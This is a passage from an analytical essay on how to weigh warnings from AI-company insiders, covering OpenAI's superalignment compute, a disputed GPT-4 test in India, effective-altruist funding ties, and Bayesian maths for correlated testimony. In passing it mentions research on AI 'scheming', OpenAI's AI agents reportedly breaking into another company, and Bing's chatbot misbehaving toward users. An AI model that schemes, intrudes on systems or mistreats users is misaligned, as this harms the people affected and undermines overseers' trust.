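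The evidence about computing power is weaker. When OpenAI announced the superalignment team, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to that, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. They asked Kahn not to name them because they feared for their jobs or their equity. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

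Leike had made a narrower complaint under his own name, that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five of the sources supported him and said the shortage grew worse after the board crisis. Another said the team had been short from the beginning. All six described a shortage, but their disagreement about its timing matters for anyone who wants to blame it on Altman's return.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise is harder to decide, because the promise was vague. One source said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. At 5 percent a year, OpenAI would have owed the team only about 4 percent when it disbanded the group ten months after the announcement. Kahn does not report how much the team received, so OpenAI may have been meeting the least generous version of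 its promise. Disbanding the team so early makes that defence less persuasive, though Goldman reports that some members continued similar work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's allocation records could largely settle what the team received, and the company has had good reason to publish them if they show it kept its promise.

Kokotajlo's claim about a Microsoft test in India took longest to resolve. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing acting strangely towards users,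 and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

The information already public did not settle the matter. Fortune (2023) had reported signs that users in India encountered Bing's misbehaving chatbot months before it became notorious. Microsoft had said, in a statement Semafor quoted, that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 using "earlier models". This was consistent with Shaw's denial but did not establish which model Microsoft was using there two years later. Microsoft also dates the joint board's processes to 2021, which means that a review procedure existed before the disputed test. That date is hard to reconcile with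 Shaw's reference to a predecessor.

Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI also reported that Altman had failed to tell his board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, according to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays its findings and adds that Microsoft confirmed after publication that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

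Kokotajlo was therefore right about the model. Microsoft's admission, as Madhyamam describes it, does not cover the missing approval. The evidence for that is the reporting by Hagey and The New Yorker. Hilton told The New Yorker that the incident had been "kind of completely ignored", but he is not a very independent witness, because he had signed the open letter alongside Kokotajlo. Microsoft is a much better witness about the model, because its admission contradicted its own earlier denial.

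The fuller account is also somewhat more favorable to OpenAI than Kokotajlo's. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, the episode is better evidence that the joint safety board was weak than that OpenAI was eager to skip the review.

Part of Leike's remark about "shiny products" concerns a change in how OpenAI divided its attention and resources, and some evidence besides the computing shortage supports it. The Sun Journal reported that, according to three unnamed people, members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry through tests of GPT-4o to meet a May 2024 launch date. The company had sent out invitations to a party for the product before the testing began. The Mendocino Voice reported that Campbell testified under oath that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her time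 there.

Whether this change was bad is a question of values, and partly of how to make AI safe. In reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him and promised to keep "elevating" the company's safety work. They wanted more testing of models under development and less reliance on theories about future ones. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial AI products need a lot of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Someone who thinks the mission does need that computing power, and that products pay for it, could accept every fact Leike reported and still defend the company's priorities.

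Kokotajlo estimated that about fourteen people had left OpenAI. He gave this figure four months after his own departure, so he probably relied partly on friends who were still there. The total is believable, since Goldman named ten people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo also suspected that the others had left because they shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it, but he admitted that he could not speak for all of them. A correct count would not show why each person resigned.

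In 2024 he forecast a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. While at an AI safety organisation, he had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. He brought the date forward after seeing how quickly AI was improving, so his timeline was not simply a belief he had brought to OpenAI. The New York Times reported no comparable reason for his 70 percent estimate.

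Kokotajlo's 70 percent estimate is also very hard to test. If AI never harms humanity on that scale, he will have given that outcome a 30 percent chance, while a sceptic who put the risk at 1 percent will have given it 99 percent. The result would favour the sceptic by a factor of about three, which is far too little to refute Kokotajlo's estimate. If a catastrophe does happen, few people will be in a position to evaluate the forecast. His later forecasts are a better guide to his skill because they were detailed enough to score.

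### Why the letter contained so few specifics

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raised a reasonable objection on the day the letter came out. It said anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed, because Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was about the Bing test, which Microsoft denied. It also criticized people who sign such letters for not connecting their general worries to particular products and decisions, and for saying little about what safe development would look like in practice. Platformer expected readers who already disbelieved the "AI doomers" to take the letter as more proof that they had no compelling evidence.

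The signatories' reply, in the letter, was that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Under such laws, an employee who reveals a legal but dangerous test may have no protection. Platformer accepted this as a possible explanation and argued that AI workers should be free to describe what they see.

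OpenAI had promised by then to release former employees from the non-disparagement clause, which restricted criticism of the company. But a separate duty of confidentiality covers the company's private information, so a former employee who is free to call OpenAI reckless may still be unable to publish the memo that would prove it. The four signatories who still worked there could also lose their jobs.

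It does not answer the complaint about what safe development would look like. Someone could propose, without needing a secret document, that a company publish its safety tests before each release, for example. The four principles are proposals about who may speak and to whom, and a company could adopt all four without changing how it builds or tests a model.

The reply also isn't evidence that something damaging remained hidden. An employee who had alarming memos and one who had only a general unease could both sign the same letter and give the same reason for their silence, so the lack of detail is weak evidence either way.

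Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former OpenAI employees, including Hilton, Kokotajlo and Campbell, asked in April 2025 to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. The following year, Campbell testified in detail about the closure of her team and her worry that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. Her testimony and the India test suggest that at least some former employees could support their general complaints with details. But these details concern management and missed procedures, and none comes close to showing that a catastrophe is likely.

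### Two mistakes

Kokotajlo was right about the exit contracts and about GPT-4 in India, so people should take his next report from inside a company more seriously. It would be a mistake to conclude that his 70 percent estimate is probably right too, because correctly passing on what colleagues said about a test in 2022 takes different abilities from estimating how a technology that does not yet exist will behave.

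If companies bypass their own safety boards when the stakes are modest, they may do so when the stakes are high, so the observations should raise anyone's estimate of the risk a little. To reach 70 percent, a person also needs to believe that someone will soon build very powerful AI, that it will be hard to control and that nobody will step in when things start to go wrong. The India test is no evidence for the first two. The observations can also be true but unrepresentative, because a worried employee will remember the review that Microsoft skipped better than the ones that went smoothly.

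The opposite mistake is to let a disputed forecast discredit an observation. In June 2024, a reader who distrusted Kokotajlo on everything because he put the chance of disaster for humanity at 70 percent would have wrongly believed Microsoft's account of the India test, which the company did not change for nearly two years. Kokotajlo's pessimism was a fair reason to look for a second source, since someone who expects recklessness may be too quick to believe a story about it, especially one he heard from others. But his pessimism was not evidence that Bing had been running a different model.

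## Establishing what ties the warners have to one another

When several employees give the same warning, their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it separately. People who dismiss the warnings as ideology point to the grants, jobs and friendships that connect the employees, and many of these ties are real. But a tie weakens this evidence only if one person could have passed the belief to another through it, and most lists of ties don't identify which ones meet that condition.

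### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, the best-known funder of AI safety work, grew out of the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, describes how the couple's foundation formed a partnership in 2011 with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky had co-founded. The partners later named it Open Philanthropy, and it became independent in 2017. It took its current name in November 2025 because it was working with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million that year from donors other than the couple's foundation.

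According to estimates that Hao cites, funding for EA-backed AI safety research exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Coefficient Giving alone now spends far more. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its spending on technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed another $352 million in August 2026 and expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives a much smaller total, a little over $205 million since January 2024, probably because it counted a narrower set of grants.

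Most of this money goes to non-profits, universities and individual researchers. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind get their salaries from the companies, so they are more likely to have received a grant before they joined, through a fellowship, or after they left. An employee who hopes to move to a grant-funded non-profit has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The prospect of such a job also makes resigning less of a sacrifice.

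Some of the same donors invested in Anthropic. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz took part in its $124 million funding round in 2021 and that the couple's stake was worth an estimated $500 million by mid-November 2025. They had moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". A Substack post, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the round's lead investor and an observer on Anthropic's board. Sam Bankman-Fried was also an early investor, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*.

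These investments create conflicts of interest, but the conflicts don't obviously encourage alarm. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. A $36 million grant from Coefficient supports Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company. If future grants depend on the price of AI shares, organisations like Redwood have a financial reason to go easy on AI companies.

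### How people reach the companies

Many people took these jobs because the community advised them to. Hao writes that people on EA and AI safety forums encouraged readers to work at the major AI companies, especially OpenAI and DeepMind, which they thought needed more watchdogs. Around 2021, as the community grew, many of its members joined Anthropic and others refilled the safety teams at OpenAI. Career advisers such as the EA-affiliated 80,000 Hours also steered people towards work on AI.

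Others come through training programmes. The best known is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Transformer reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, that the programme is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, and that a tight circle of EA-aligned donors funds it. A place at MATS is probably weaker evidence of someone's worldview than it once was, because a programme that popular also attracts people who simply want a good job.

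Researchers in the community discuss their work on LessWrong and its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Working on AI alignment professionally isn't enough to join the Forum, since applicants must first earn "significant trust" from existing members. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that one reason researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual academic venues was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Many of these researchers also live with, date and socialise with one another.

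Transformer's account of this insularity is fairly credible, because Coefficient is its main funder and the article criticises the world that Coefficient pays for. But the article also gives examples of open disagreement. Krueger published his complaints on LessWrong itself. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what the internal parts of an AI model are doing) "misguided" and partly blamed grant-makers and Anthropic's leaders for it. If he is right, funders can influence what a whole field works on, although some people in it are evidently still willing to disagree openly.

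### What researchers and insiders have found

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed academic account of the community. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of California, Los Angeles, examined four ways members form and spread ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that the overlapping groups form one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and that its recruiting and research reinforce each other.

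They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books like *Superintelligence* and finds forums about the future of AI. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading papers from the same forums. By the time the student warns the public, the community may have influenced both their choice of job and how they interpret what happened there.

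The study is good evidence that the community has channels through which beliefs can spread. The researchers examined how the community develops and maintains itself, not how much it shapes any one member's opinion. They also mostly left out parallel communities, so their work doesn't show whether AI safety is more closed than, for instance, research on AI ethics.

According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the same work shows that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks "monoculture". The field may have become more varied since. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how AI safety expanded in response to such criticism to include broader work on governance and on the safety of whole systems.

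Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who knew the movement from the inside, had made a similar criticism earlier. She objected to "value alignment", the movement's preference for working with people who share its aims and ways of thinking. Such people work together efficiently, but they are likely to share blind spots and to be slow to notice their own errors. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an essay she wrote after FTX collapsed, she described the movement as "increasingly insular, confident, and ignorant". She was reporting her own observations, not a survey, and she agreed with readers that her earlier warnings were not specific enough to count as a prophecy. Her account still deserves more weight than the same criticism from a political opponent, who would have more to gain from making it.

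Researchers quoted by Transformer noted that a small, overlapping set of authors from one tight-knit community had written most of the published papers on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They worried that concerned researchers would read too much into ambiguous behaviour. An employee who cites five such papers may therefore have fewer than five independent pieces of evidence.

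### Which ties could carry a belief

The table ranks kinds of tie by how strongly they suggest that one person's belief depends on another's, starting with the weakest.

| Tie between two warners | What could pass along it | What would show that it did |
|---|---|---|
| A shared acquaintance | Usually nothing relevant to the warning | Messages or statements about the subject |
| The same funder | Pressure to favour or avoid some conclusions | A change of position after a grant |
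| The same forum or career adviser | Arguments and vocabulary | The same argument in both people's writing |
| The same training programme or mentor | A whole way of analysing the problem | The same steps, with the same gaps |
| The same team | Facts, rumours and each other's alarm | An account of who saw what, and who only heard about it |
| The same document or informant behind both statements | The claim itself | Tracing both statements back to it |
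| One person repeats the other's estimate | The number itself | The same figure, with no separate reasoning |

The order is a judgment, and particular cases will break it. A close friend can be more persuasive than a course, for example.

Dario Amodei has well-documented personal ties to the movement. Karnofsky is his brother-in-law and, The Standard reports, was once his roommate. Amodei has presumably heard the movement's arguments at length. But his estimate of the risk of catastrophe is far below that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, so he can't have simply copied Yudkowsky's view.

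The strongest kinds of dependence between warners don't require a shared ideology. Ilya Sutskever's memo about Sam Altman, for example, repeated stories from Mira Murati that he hadn't checked, so on those points their two accounts were little better evidence than one.

Other ties affect when people speak rather than what they believe. The departures of Sutskever and Jan Leike spurred other former OpenAI employees to speak out in 2024, NZ Herald reported, and one lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, worked for free for the group behind that year's open letter. These ties help explain why so many warnings came within a few weeks, but they don't affect whether OpenAI's exit contracts contained the clause the former employees described.

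### Why colleagues agree

People in the same network can agree because people who are already worried choose AI jobs, because the community persuades its members, or because colleagues see the same facts. How much weight their agreement deserves depends on which of these causes produced it.

Someone who thinks a disease is dangerous is more likely to study it, but that doesn't make the belief false. Still, if safety teams attract people who were already worried, the number of worried safety researchers is weak evidence of what a typical well-informed person would conclude. This selection also works in the other direction, since people who think the danger is exaggerated are probably more willing to join product teams or found AI companies.

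Persuasion isn't necessarily a fault either, because the argument may be sound. But if it contains a mistake, everyone who accepted it will share that mistake. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who was sceptical when AI became a major cause in the movement and found it "a little bit off-putting". He now thinks he was "totally wrong". AFP does not report what changed his mind, so readers can't tell whether it was his friends' arguments or the progress of AI itself.

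The warners' agreement is most valuable when it comes from shared observation, at least if each person saw the evidence directly and didn't just hear about it from a colleague.

An AI company could separate these causes fairly well by asking all its staff, anonymously, how likely they think a catastrophe is. It would ask when they join and every six months afterwards. The following results, with invented numbers, would point to different causes:

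- Safety researchers average 30 percent on their first day and 30 percent two years later, while product engineers stay at 5 percent throughout. This suggests selection.
- Safety researchers arrive at 5 percent and rise to 30 percent after joining a community reading group, while teammates who did not join stay at 5 percent. This suggests persuasion, though the people who joined may already have been more open to the idea.
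- Estimates rise from 5 to 15 percent across the company, including among engineers with no ties to the community, in the month after an alarming internal test. This suggests that people are responding to the test.

Outsiders rarely have such data, but they can look for rougher evidence. Old posts and interviews may show what a warner believed before taking the job. If the belief came from colleagues or a forum, the warner's reasoning will often match a text already in circulation. People who saw something for themselves can usually name the event or document, and their accounts tend to differ in small ways because each saw a different part of it. The best sign that the warners observed the same thing is that a colleague with no ties to the community also reports it.

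One person's beliefs can have several causes. Daniel Kokotajlo came to OpenAI from an AI safety organisation, which suggests he was already worried about AI. He came to expect AGI much sooner after seeing how quickly AI was improving, which suggests that what he observed also shaped his views. He learned from other people that Microsoft lacked approval for its test in India. A critic who shows that he was worried before he joined OpenAI has explained part of his general outlook, but not how he knew about the test.

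### What a network map can show

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. That month a writer who publishes as DataRepublican announced a map of the effective altruism network, saying that people had followed the money behind the calls for a slowdown and kept finding effective altruists. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture, had already documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of AI or a moratorium. She traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, according to Fortune (2025).

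Maps like these can show how concentrated the funding is and expose conflicts of interest. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, for example, reports that Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies, although he was an early investor in one of those companies. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on its ratings. SaferAI has still downgraded companies, but readers of its ratings should know about both connections.

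The data behind a map of these ties can be poor. Manifund publishes a database of donations compiled from various sources, and warns that AI labeled most of the donations by cause, that the labels may be wrong, and that some fund totals are guesses.

Funding totals can also mislead when every record is accurate. In an article about AI "doomerism", the New York Post reported that a network of donors centred on Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion. A blog post, *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, called the coverage deceptive. The total very probably includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI. Forbes India reports that the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health, and Coefficient's figures for AI safety in 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million.

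Even a perfect map of the warners' ties would leave out most of what a reader needs to judge a warning. A line between a researcher and a funder doesn't show whether the researcher's worry came before or after the grant, or what the researcher saw at work. If a map linked Coxon to a dozen EA organisations, it would contain no information about what happened inside Anthropic.

The lines also connect people who disagree. Moskovitz and Tallinn have funded both Anthropic and research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity, so a map links the people building the technology to the people who want to slow it down. And because EA donors dominate the funding of AI safety, almost all specialists in the field will have some link to them, whether their work is careful or careless. To show that the ties cause the belief, a mapmaker would have to compare people who have them with similar people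 who don't, find that the first group is more worried, and rule out other explanations.

DataRepublican fills this gap with a theory that effective altruists don't think they have to explain how AI would kill everyone, because any probability above zero, multiplied by the harm of extinction, is enough to justify action. Some people may reason this way, but grant records can't show who does. A critic would have to find the argument in what a particular warner wrote or said.

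### People who refuse the name

Effective altruism has no membership list, and many people with ties to it avoid the name. Hao writes that many people in the tech industry quickly disaffiliated from the movement after FTX collapsed, but that its social networks, values and jargon remained. Tuna told Forbes India that she prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label". Amodei says he is not part of the movement, though AFP describes him as a key figure in its early days.

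Critics are right that someone who stops calling themselves an effective altruist can still have ties to the movement. Someone who went through an EA-funded fellowship in 2021 still learned what it taught, and may have dropped the label only because it had become embarrassing. But people also leave movements because they no longer agree with them.

Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, proposes to stop arguing about membership and ask instead who "has been formed by a recognizable complex of ideas and methods" and acts on it. This is a sensible way to describe an influence that extends beyond people who call themselves effective altruists. But it is hard to apply to a particular person unless the critic specifies beforehand what counts as having been formed by those ideas. Otherwise the critic treats worry about AI as evidence of the influence, then uses the influence to explain the worry.

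The charge becomes impossible to test when critics take a researcher's admission of being an effective altruist as confirmation, and a denial as a sign that the researcher is hiding something. Suppose that 8 in 10 effective altruists would deny the label if asked, and that everyone else would too. A denial would then lower the odds that someone is an effective altruist by a fifth, which makes it weak evidence against membership. It could raise the odds only if effective altruists denied the label more often than other people did.

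DataRepublican also claims that effective altruists would be just as scared in a world without AI. This is hard to test, but the movement's spending on other causes offers a partial check. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health has received much more of the movement's money than AI for many years, though Coefficient's plan to spend over $1 billion on AI safety in 2026 may be narrowing the gap.

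A critic can make the charge testable by listing in advance which ties count, such as a job or grant from a named funder, a place on a training programme, regular posts on the forums, or calling oneself an effective altruist. Each tie needs a date so readers can see whether it came before the belief. The charge doesn't apply to anyone without such ties, however worried they are about AI. By this standard, a critic can fairly write that Amodei has close personal ties to a leading effective altruist. To call him a secret member, the critic would need evidence that his denial is false.

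## How much agreement among connected people is worth

Agreement among connected people is usually stronger evidence than one person's word, but weaker than agreement among the same number of strangers. How strong it is depends on how likely they are to be wrong together. Nobody has measured that likelihood for AI employees, so the calculations below use illustrative numbers, except for the sizes of two open letters.

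### The effective number of sources

Suppose that thirteen employees, the number who signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn, each estimate what percentage of a company's computing power went to safety research. Each estimate is the true percentage plus an error. The errors have the same typical size and average out to zero in the long run, and any two people's errors have the same correlation, ρ. If ρ is 0, knowing one person's error doesn't help in guessing another's, and if ρ is 1, everyone makes the same error.

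Let σ² be the variance of each person's error, which here is the average of its square. To get the variance of the average of n estimates, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by n². There are n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². So:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If m people made fully independent errors of the same size, the variance of their average would be σ² / m. The two variances are equal when:

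m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This m is the effective number of sources, the number of independent people whose estimates would carry as much information as the connected group's. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) modeled experts' errors with a joint distribution, often a normal one, and showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

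At a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the thirteen employees are worth 13 / 3.4, or 3.8, independent sources. At ρ = 0.5, they are worth 13 / 7, or 1.9. If each person is typically wrong by 4 percentage points, the average of thirteen independent estimates is typically wrong by 1.1 points. This error rises to 2.0 points at ρ = 0.2 and 2.9 points at ρ = 0.5.

| Correlation (ρ) | Worth of 13 sources | Worth of 1,100 sources | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
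|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 1,100 | None |
| 0.05 | 8.1 | 19.7 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A 2026 open letter had about 1,100 signatories. At a correlation of ρ = 0.2, they would be worth 5.0 independent sources, hardly more than the thirteen would be, and another million signatures would not raise the total above 5.

This ceiling exists because each person's error has two parts, one that everybody shares and one that is their own. As more people join, the personal parts tend to cancel out, because some are too high and others too low, but the shared part stays the same size. Its variance is ρσ², the same as for an average of 1/ρ independent estimates.

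One outsider's estimate can therefore add more information than the estimates of another thousand colleagues. If someone whose errors were unrelated to the group's joined the 1,100, the effective number would rise from about 5 to about 6. But the reader would have to weigh her estimate against the group's combined estimate, because a simple average of all 1,101 would give hers almost no weight.

Clemen and Winkler found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly when sources are dependent. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile for this reason, though how much experts agree varies a lot by field.

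The formula is exact only under its assumptions, which real groups don't fully meet. Some members know more than others, and close colleagues make far more similar errors than people on different teams do. A signature is also not a numerical estimate. The formula is best used to get a rough sense of how many independent sources a letter represents, and quoting "3.8 sources" as a finding about thirteen actual people misuses it.

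Correlations can also be negative, when people's biases point in opposite directions. At ρ = −0.5, two people are worth four independent ones, because their errors partly cancel out. A worried safety researcher and a product manager who thinks the worry is silly might be such a pair. If they both say that the company cut a test short, their agreement is worth more than agreement between two neutral colleagues.

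### Yes-or-no reports

Most warnings are statements that people either make or don't make, so a calculation with probabilities suits them better. For example, a reader might start by giving a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that a company released a system before finishing a safety test. In this example, employees in a position to know would report an unfinished test 80 percent of the time if the test was unfinished. They would also report one 20 percent of the time if the test was finished, because they had misread something or believed a false story.

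A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 80 / 20, or 4. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, the reader multiplies the odds by this ratio. One report turns odds of 1 to 9 into 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 percent.

What a second matching report adds depends on where it came from:

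- If the second employee checked separately, her report also has a ratio of 4. The odds become 16 to 9, or 64 percent.
- If she merely copies the first, she will agree with him whether he is right or wrong. Her report has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 31 percent.
- If there is a 50 percent chance that she copied and a 50 percent chance that she checked, she would agree with a true report 90 percent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and with a false one 60 percent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). The ratio is 1.5, the odds become 6 to 9, and the probability is 40 percent.

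In the third result, an even chance of copying removes more than half of the second report's value, so the answer is below the roughly 47 percent that halving would give. Two employees are more likely to agree if one copied the other, so learning that they agree raises the probability of copying above one half.

### Speakers who are disposed to warn

A person's warning can also be weak evidence even if he hasn't copied anyone. Suppose an employee is so worried about AI that he would warn of a serious problem 90 percent of the time if there was one and 60 percent of the time if there wasn't. His warning has a likelihood ratio of 90 / 60, or 1.5, so a reader who thought there was a 10 percent chance of a serious problem would raise that estimate to only about 14 percent.

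This is the best argument for calling an individual's warning ideological, and it doesn't require the speaker to be dishonest or foolish. His warning is weaker because he would probably have given it anyway.

People are right to take notice when someone who likes the company complains. Suppose a colleague who is fond of the company would speak up about a real problem 30 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 3 percent of the time. She would miss most problems, but she is 10 times as likely to give a warning when there is a problem as when there isn't, so her warning would raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a real problem from 10 percent to 53 percent.

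A critic who argues this way should also be reassured when the worried employee says nothing. The employee would stay silent 10 percent of the time if there was a problem and 40 percent of the time if there wasn't, so his silence should lower the reader's estimate of the chance of a problem from 10 percent to about 3 percent. Critics who discount every warning from such people, but aren't reassured when they have no complaint, aren't treating them as predictable.

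The rates depend on the statement as well as the speaker. Someone who would call almost any AI company reckless may almost never falsely claim that a contract contains a particular clause, because anyone with the contract could expose him. His false-alarm rate might be 60 percent for the first statement and 1 percent for the second. To use this argument against a specific report, a critic has to estimate how often the speaker would make that report if it were false. The critic may be able to get that figure from the speaker's past reports, but not from a list of his affiliations.

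The number of signatures on an employee letter means little without the number of people who could have signed it. If a company has 1,000 employees and 2 percent of them would sign a general letter about safety however well the company was run, about 20 signatures are not evidence of a problem. Twenty employees each saying they had seen a record of an unfinished test would be stronger evidence, because few people would invent that.

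### Shared evidence and shared assumptions

People's errors are usually weakly correlated when they report what they observed and strongly correlated when they make forecasts. Employees who each saw an event or record at their company directly tend to make unrelated mistakes when they report it. One might misremember a date, while another misunderstands a budget. Colleagues and records can also correct a mistake before it spreads.

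Forecasts of catastrophe depend much more on assumptions than observations of what happened inside a company do. If the forecasters took their assumptions from the same books and colleagues, one mistaken assumption will push all their forecasts in the same direction, and years can pass without an event to correct it. If we assume, for illustration, a correlation of 0.05 between observations and 0.5 between forecasts, the same thirteen people would be worth 8.1 independent sources on what happened inside the company and 1.9 on what AI will do.

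There are exceptions. Ten employees who heard about an observable event from the same manager have highly correlated errors, and forecasters can start from very different assumptions. Investors and engineers who expect AI to go well often share employers, conferences and financial interests, so their agreement may also be worth much less than agreement among the same number of unconnected people.

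Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives an example of people who are dependent without having met. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by their strut, and one person, Dawn, judges it by their head movements. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever applies one wrongly. If everyone else calls a particular chicken male and Dawn calls it female, the two answers are equally likely, because the millions all used the same method and so count as one source.

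Something similar may happen among people who learned to think about AI from the same course. Each can work through the argument alone and honestly reach the same conclusion, but their agreement will mostly be evidence that they applied the argument correctly. The comparison exaggerates how much their conclusions depend on the course, though, because arguments about AI leave plenty of room for judgment and people can misapply what they learned.

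Shared evidence has a different effect from a shared assumption. Suppose five engineers have read the same internal memo saying that the company did not finish a safety test. Such a memo would say this 80 percent of the time if the test was unfinished and 20 percent of the time if it was finished, and each engineer has a 95 percent chance of remembering the memo correctly. One engineer's account raises the reader's estimate of the probability that the test was unfinished from 10 percent to 27 percent. If all five give the same account, the estimate rises to 31 percent, about what it would be if the reader had seen the memo.

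The five accounts leave almost no doubt about what the memo said, but they are not evidence that its writer was right. An investigator would have to check that against other evidence, such as the test records. If the engineers share only an assumption about how companies behave, there is no memo to request, and the reader has to examine the assumption itself.

Any figure for ρ is a guess, because nobody can observe the same employees being wrong about the same company hundreds of times. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports experiments in which people estimated correlations somewhat better with experience of the variables and with training in a method. Averaging the results of several methods could also help. A careful reader would check whether the conclusion changes across a range of correlations. With thirteen people, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.5 roughly halves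 the effective number of sources but leaves it above one.

### Whether a follower's opinion counts

Philosophers have argued about whether an opinion that depends entirely on someone else's adds anything. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the best-known argument that it does not. He asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the larger group.

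His main example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Call the guru X, a follower Y and the disputed claim H. The likelihood ratio for both of them believing H is the product of two ratios:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

The first ratio measures what the guru's opinion is worth. A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether H is true or false, so the second ratio is 1 / 1. Multiplying by 1 leaves the first ratio unchanged, no matter how many blind followers agree.

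The result holds even if the follower sometimes disagrees with the guru. If the follower agrees 80 percent of the time whether or not the guru is right, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The follower may be highly accurate, because the guru is, but their agreement gives no further evidence to someone who has already heard the guru.

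A second person's agreement adds evidence if she is more likely to agree with the first person when he is right than when he is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. She may have separate evidence, as a second eyewitness does. Or she may listen to his reasons, look for flaws he missed, and agree only if she finds none that undermine his case. A safety researcher who learned an argument on a training programme is still a partly independent source if she accepted it only after trying hard to refute it.

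In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady argued that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general, and he offered a qualified defence of going by how many experts are on each side. Alves and Posselt explain his reply in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* with the example of a weather forecaster. Suppose several sensible people believe tomorrow will be cold only because a particular forecaster predicts it. They may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, because they know how often this one has been right. Their agreement is then evidence that she is reliable.

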